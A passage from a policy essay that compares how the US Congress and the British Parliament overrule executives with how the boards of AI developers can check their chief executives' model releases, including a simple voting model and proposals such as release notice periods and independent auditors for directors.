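These resolutions rarely succeed because presidents almost never sign one that overturns their own administration's rules, according to American Action Forum (2025), a policy institute that tracks the resolutions. The Act therefore works mainly after an election, when one party has taken both the White House and Congress. A "look-back" provision lets the new Congress vote to overturn rules from the last 60 legislative days of the old one.

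| Year | Rules overturned | Signed by | Mostly issued under |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2001 | 1 | George W. Bush | Clinton |
| 2017 | 15 | Trump | Obama |
| 2018 | 1 | Trump | Obama |
| 2021 | 3 | Biden | Trump |
| 2025 | 22 | Trump | Biden |
| 2026 | At least 1 | Trump | Biden |

In the pre-2026 years missing from the table, Congress overturned no rules. Ballotpedia's *Federal agency rules repealed under the Congressional Review Act* (2025) lists 42 successful resolutions by the end of 2025, of which Trump signed 38. It also lists 17 that failed after presidents vetoed them, including 11 that Biden vetoed in 2023 and 2024.

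So the Act has been a good way to reverse a previous president's decisions and close to useless against a sitting president who objects. Brugger (2026) reported in *How Republicans supercharged a Clinton rule-busting law* that, as of February 2026, Democrats had not passed a single resolution against the second Trump administration's rules. Bublé (2026) described in *Senate Rejects Bid To Block Fast-Track Immigration Appeals* how they failed again in June to block a rule that speeds up the dismissal of immigration appeals. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, so the next Congress may pass some resolutions, but Trump can veto them.

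Republicans have also used the Act to cancel decisions that few people had considered rules. Most of those that Congress canceled in 2025 concerned the environment, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Weaponization of the Congressional Review Act in 2025* (2026). In January 2023 the Biden administration barred new mining for 20 years on about 225,000 acres near Minnesota's Boundary Waters wilderness. In April 2026 the Senate voted 50–49 to cancel the ban, and Trump signed the resolution 11 days later, according to FOX 9's *Boundary Waters mining ban ends after Trump approves rolled back protections* (2026). The resolution doesn't approve a mine, and the company that wants to build one had lost two leases it needs.

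Congress could still vote to overturn the ban more than three years later because the Biden administration had never submitted it as a rule. The time limit for a fast-track vote normally starts only when Congress receives the rule, so an administration that doesn't report a decision leaves it open to reversal for longer. Boards could use the same principle. If a chief executive has to report releases to the directors, the period for challenging a release should start with the report, not the launch.

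The stretching has met some resistance. In September 2026 a federal judge ruled against the EPA's attempt to open California's vehicle emission waivers to disapproval (Goldberg, 2026, *Judge Decries 'Gamesmanship' In Nixing EPA Waiver Moves*). Brugger notes that the Senate's adviser on procedure had said the waivers weren't rules, but Republicans went ahead. An attempt to cancel the management plan for a national monument in Utah stalled in Congress (Myskow, 2026, *Utah National Monument Survives Attempt to Rescind its Management Plan*).

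The ban on similar rules is also in dispute. An appeals court panel read it broadly in 2025, but the full court will reconsider the question (Guillén, 2026, *Appeals court to reconsider key Congressional Review Act prohibition*). A board needs a similar ban. Without one, if directors withdraw a model and the chief executive releases a nearly identical one under a new name a month later, the directors have to start again.

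### The border emergency of 2019

In 2019 majorities in both chambers of Congress tried to overrule President Trump and failed. He had asked for $5.7 billion for barriers on the Mexican border, and Congress gave him $1.375 billion. On February 15 he declared a national emergency to redirect military construction money to the project.

The National Emergencies Act of 1976 originally let both chambers end an emergency without the president's consent. After *Chadha*, Congress changed the law to require a joint resolution, which the president can veto. The House voted 245–182 to end the border emergency, and the Senate agreed by 59–41, with 12 Republicans in favor. Trump vetoed the resolution on March 15. On March 26 the House voted 248–181 to override the veto, 38 votes short of the two-thirds required.

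Congress tried again in the autumn, with the same outcome. The emergency lasted until Joe Biden ended it on his first day as president in January 2021. Under the 1976 rules, the votes in February and March 2019 would have been enough to end it.

Legislators sometimes fight over whether to vote at all. In February 2026 House leaders tried to block votes on Trump's emergency tariffs until July 31, although the emergencies law requires such votes within 15 days. Thomas Massie, a Republican opponent, complained that the proposal "literally says a day is not a day." Roll Call's *House rejects rule that would block floor votes to end tariffs* (2026) reports that it failed 214–217 after three Republicans joined all the Democrats. Whoever sets the agenda can protect an executive by preventing a vote, which is a reason not to let a chief executive decide what a board discusses.

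### Budgets, subpoenas and impeachment

A budget ban can succeed where a disapproval resolution would fail, because the president has to accept the ban or reject a bill the government needs. In June 1973 Richard Nixon vetoed a bill that would have immediately cut off money for bombing Cambodia, and the House failed to override him. But he needed Congress to keep funding the government, so he accepted a cutoff from August 15, and the bombing stopped that day. McCubbins and colleagues add that putting many such bans into one large bill helps legislators stick together, even if each dislikes a few of them. A president may still find the money elsewhere, as the border emergency shows.

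Congress can also subpoena documents and testimony, but the executive can delay for years. In April 2019 a House committee subpoenaed Don McGahn, Trump's former White House lawyer. He testified in June 2021, after a court fight and more than four months after Trump left office. If someone defies a subpoena, Congress can refer them for prosecution, but the prosecutors work for the executive branch.

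To remove a president, a majority of the House must impeach him (formally accuse him), and two-thirds of the Senate must then convict him. The House has impeached three presidents, Trump twice, and the Senate acquitted them every time. All eight officials the Senate has convicted were judges. But the power to remove a president can work without the full procedure. Nixon resigned in August 1974, before the House had voted, because senior Republicans told him he would lose.

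### Annulment and no-confidence votes in Britain

The British Parliament can overrule ministers by a simple majority, without risk of a veto, but it almost never does. Ministers make detailed rules called statutory instruments under powers Parliament has given them. Most become law unless the House of Commons or the House of Lords votes to annul them, usually within 40 days. The Commons last annulled one in October 1979, over the price of paraffin, and the Lords last did so in 2000.

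The number is low because the government normally has a majority in the Commons and controls most of its timetable, so an objection may never come to a vote. Neither house can amend an instrument, so members who dislike one detail must accept or reject the whole thing. The unelected Lords are more independent but reluctant to defeat elected ministers. They can still change policy without annulling an instrument. In October 2015 they voted to delay cuts to tax credits, a benefit for low earners, and the government dropped the cuts a month later.

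The Commons can also bring down the whole government with a vote of no confidence, again by a simple majority. James Callaghan's government lost such a vote by 311 to 310 in March 1979 and lost the election that followed. No government has lost a no-confidence vote since. Prime ministers are in much more danger from their own party, whose members can replace them without risking their seats in an election.

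A low voting threshold doesn't guarantee many corrections. If most voters owe their positions to the executive, a simple majority can be as hard to assemble as two-thirds of an independent body.

### A policy line from 0 to 10

A small model makes it easier to compare the effects of voting rules, preferences and costs. As an illustration, suppose every possible policy is a point on a line from 0 (most cautious) to 10 (most permissive). The old policy is $q=3$, and an executive replaces it with a more permissive one, $x$. The overseers can cancel the change and go back to 3.

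One person's vote decides the outcome, and that person prefers policy $m$. Undoing the change costs $c$, measured in the same units as distance on the line. The person votes for reversal if the new policy is further from $m$ than the old one by more than this cost:

$$|x-m|>|q-m|+c$$

When the president will veto any disapproval, Congress needs enough votes to override the veto. Suppose the legislator whose vote decides the override prefers a policy of 6, and the old policy was 3. She votes to restore the old policy only if the new one is above 9, where it is further from 6 than the old one is. She may dislike a new policy of 8.5, but she lets it stand because she dislikes the old one more.

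A board can reverse the decision by a simple majority. Its median director, the middle one in a ranking from most cautious to most permissive, prefers 4, which is only 1 step from the old policy.

| Who decides | Prefers | Cost of reversal | Reversal succeeds if the new policy is |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legislator who decides an override | 6 | 0 | Beyond 9 |
| Median director | 4 | 0 | Beyond 5 |
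| Median director | 4 | 2 | Beyond 7 |
| Median director | 4 | 5 | Never within the range |

When reversal costs nothing, the board controls far more than Congress does. At a cost of 4, the two are equally weak, and at 5 the board would tolerate even a policy of 10. After OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, staff and investors quickly raised the cost of that decision.

An executive who wants the most permissive policy possible, and can predict the vote, will choose the most permissive policy that the overseer won't reverse. Congress would get a policy of 9, and the three boards would get 5, 7 and 10. None of them would reverse anything, so an outsider couldn't tell the strictest board from the weakest by counting reversals.

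A disapproval resolution can only restore the old policy, but a board can also order a different one. The median director would choose 4. If ordering that policy has the same cost $c$ as a reversal, she acts whenever the executive's policy is more than $c$ away from 4. At a cost of 5, she would therefore step in beyond 9, though she would never vote for a plain reversal. In practice, a partial correction often has a lower cost than a reversal. For example, limiting who can use an AI model upsets fewer customers than withdrawing it. This makes the board's advantage larger than it is in the formal model.

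The model leaves out important complications by assuming that everyone knows what the executive did and that the burden of reversing a decision falls equally on all directors. It also assumes that the board's deciding member is more cautious than Congress's. A median director who preferred 8 would never reverse anything, even if doing so carried no burden.

Decisions usually become harder to reverse after they take effect, so a waiting period can make correction easier. Under the US Congressional Review Act, major rules generally can't take effect for 60 days. By convention, British ministers allow at least 21 days between presenting an ordinary instrument to Parliament and bringing it into force.

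An AI developer could require its chief executive to notify the directors ten days before a major release. The release would go ahead unless a majority voted to stop it, so this is a lighter check than requiring prior approval. The directors could still object before customers had built anything on the model. They would have to watch for notices sent just before holidays, when it is harder to organize a vote.

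### Boards and legislatures side by side

The table compares Congress and the House of Commons with the board of a typical AI developer. SpaceX is an exception on removal, because its board appears to have no power to dismiss Elon Musk.

| | US Congress | House of Commons | Developer's board |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Votes to reverse a decision | Majority of both chambers, or two-thirds after a veto | Simple majority | Simple majority |
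| Removing the chief | House majority and two-thirds of the Senate, for serious misconduct | Simple majority, no reason needed | Simple majority, no reason needed |
| Information | Hearings, subpoenas, public auditors, voters' complaints | Questions to ministers, committees, public auditors, voters' complaints | Mostly management's reports, plus a right to the records |
| Staff | Thousands | Hundreds | Usually few or none of their own |
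| Money | Must approve most agency spending every year | Must approve spending, but rarely refuses | Approves the budget, but revenue keeps arriving |
| Who selects the overseers | Voters | Voters, after parties choose candidates | Shareholders, founders, a trust or existing directors |
| Publicity | Most debates and votes | Most debates and votes | Minutes normally private |
| Exposure to people leaving | Low | Low for members, higher for ministers | High |

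Boards are clearly stronger than Congress in the first two rows. A board can cancel a release without a second chamber's agreement and dismiss a chief executive without proof of misconduct. Its formal rules resemble those of the House of Commons, where the prime minister also depends on the continuing support of a majority.

Legislatures have the advantage in information and staff. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive for Congress, had more than 3,000 employees in 2024 and doesn't report to the president. OpenAI's SSC has no known staff of its own. Directors have a legal right to records that members of Congress might spend years in court trying to get, but they have to know what to ask for. Developers could fix this fairly cheaply. Even ten auditors who answered only to the directors would be a big improvement for most boards.

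Boards and Congress are more evenly matched in their control over spending than they seem. A board can cut a research budget by a simple majority, while Congress may need to override a veto. But much of an agency's funding runs out at the end of the year unless Congress acts, whereas a company usually goes on spending unless its board steps in. Control of the budget is therefore most useful to legislators, and least useful to directors, when they disagree or are too busy to act.

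Legislators are also chosen more independently of the executive than directors are. Voters can choose a Congress that opposes the president, as they did in November 2026, and he can't dismiss its members. OpenAI's Foundation directors choose their own successors, and Anthropic's founders can fill three of seven seats. But legislators depend on their parties. During the tariff vote in February 2026, Republican leaders kept the voting open while they pressed possible defectors, and Roll Call reports that Victoria Spartz, who had said she would vote no, voted yes.

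Publicity makes it harder for legislators to neglect a warning unnoticed. Voters and journalists can see how each legislator voted on the border emergency. No comparable public record exists for the directors of OpenAI or Anthropic. But open procedures don't guarantee careful work, as the unrecorded vote against Chadha shows. Directors also have a decent reason for secrecy when they discuss a security flaw that attackers could use.

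The biggest practical difference is that directors are more vulnerable than legislators to people leaving, even when directors have the stronger legal position. Tax officials who resign in protest at a decision by Congress have no rival tax system to join, but AI researchers can continue similar work elsewhere, and investors can sell their shares.

People at OpenAI threatened to leave unless Altman came back, but departures can also force an executive out. In July 2022 about 60 British ministers and aides resigned within a few days because they no longer trusted Boris Johnson, and he announced that he would resign too. He had won a confidence vote among his party's members of Parliament only a month earlier. His successor, Liz Truss, announced tax cuts that September without saying how she would pay for them. Investors sold British government bonds, and she resigned within a month.

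### Duties to a company, answers to voters

Directors and legislators are not comparable in whom they serve. Directors owe their duties to the company and its shareholders, who can sue over a breach. Members of Congress owe no such duty to the government or to anyone who finances it. Nobody can sue them over a vote, even a careless or self-interested one, but constituents can vote them out.

This affects which harms legislators and directors will try to correct. If an agency's decision closes a hospital, the local representative has a strong reason to fight it, even if the decision is good for the country as a whole. A director has much less reason to fight a decision that makes the company money but harms people elsewhere. Directors of a public benefit corporation must take those people into account, but those people still have no vote. However, directors don't face local elections, so they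 can more easily accept a short-term loss for a distant benefit.

Presidents and chief executives also have different mandates. A US president wins a national election and can claim that voters wanted the policy Congress is trying to cancel. The two-thirds rule therefore makes some sense, because it makes it harder for legislators to undo the choice of a separately elected leader. A chief executive has no such claim, except perhaps at companies where a founder holds most of the shareholder votes. There is no good democratic argument for requiring two-thirds of a board to overrule a manager it hired.

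Fire alarms, or oversight prompted by complaints, may be the hardest part of legislative oversight to bring into a company. They work in politics because legislators want the votes of the people who complain. If a hospital loses its records in an attack by AI agents, a nurse there can call her senator's office, and the senator has an electoral reason to respond. The developer's directors don't need her vote, so they lack that reason to respond if she writes to them.
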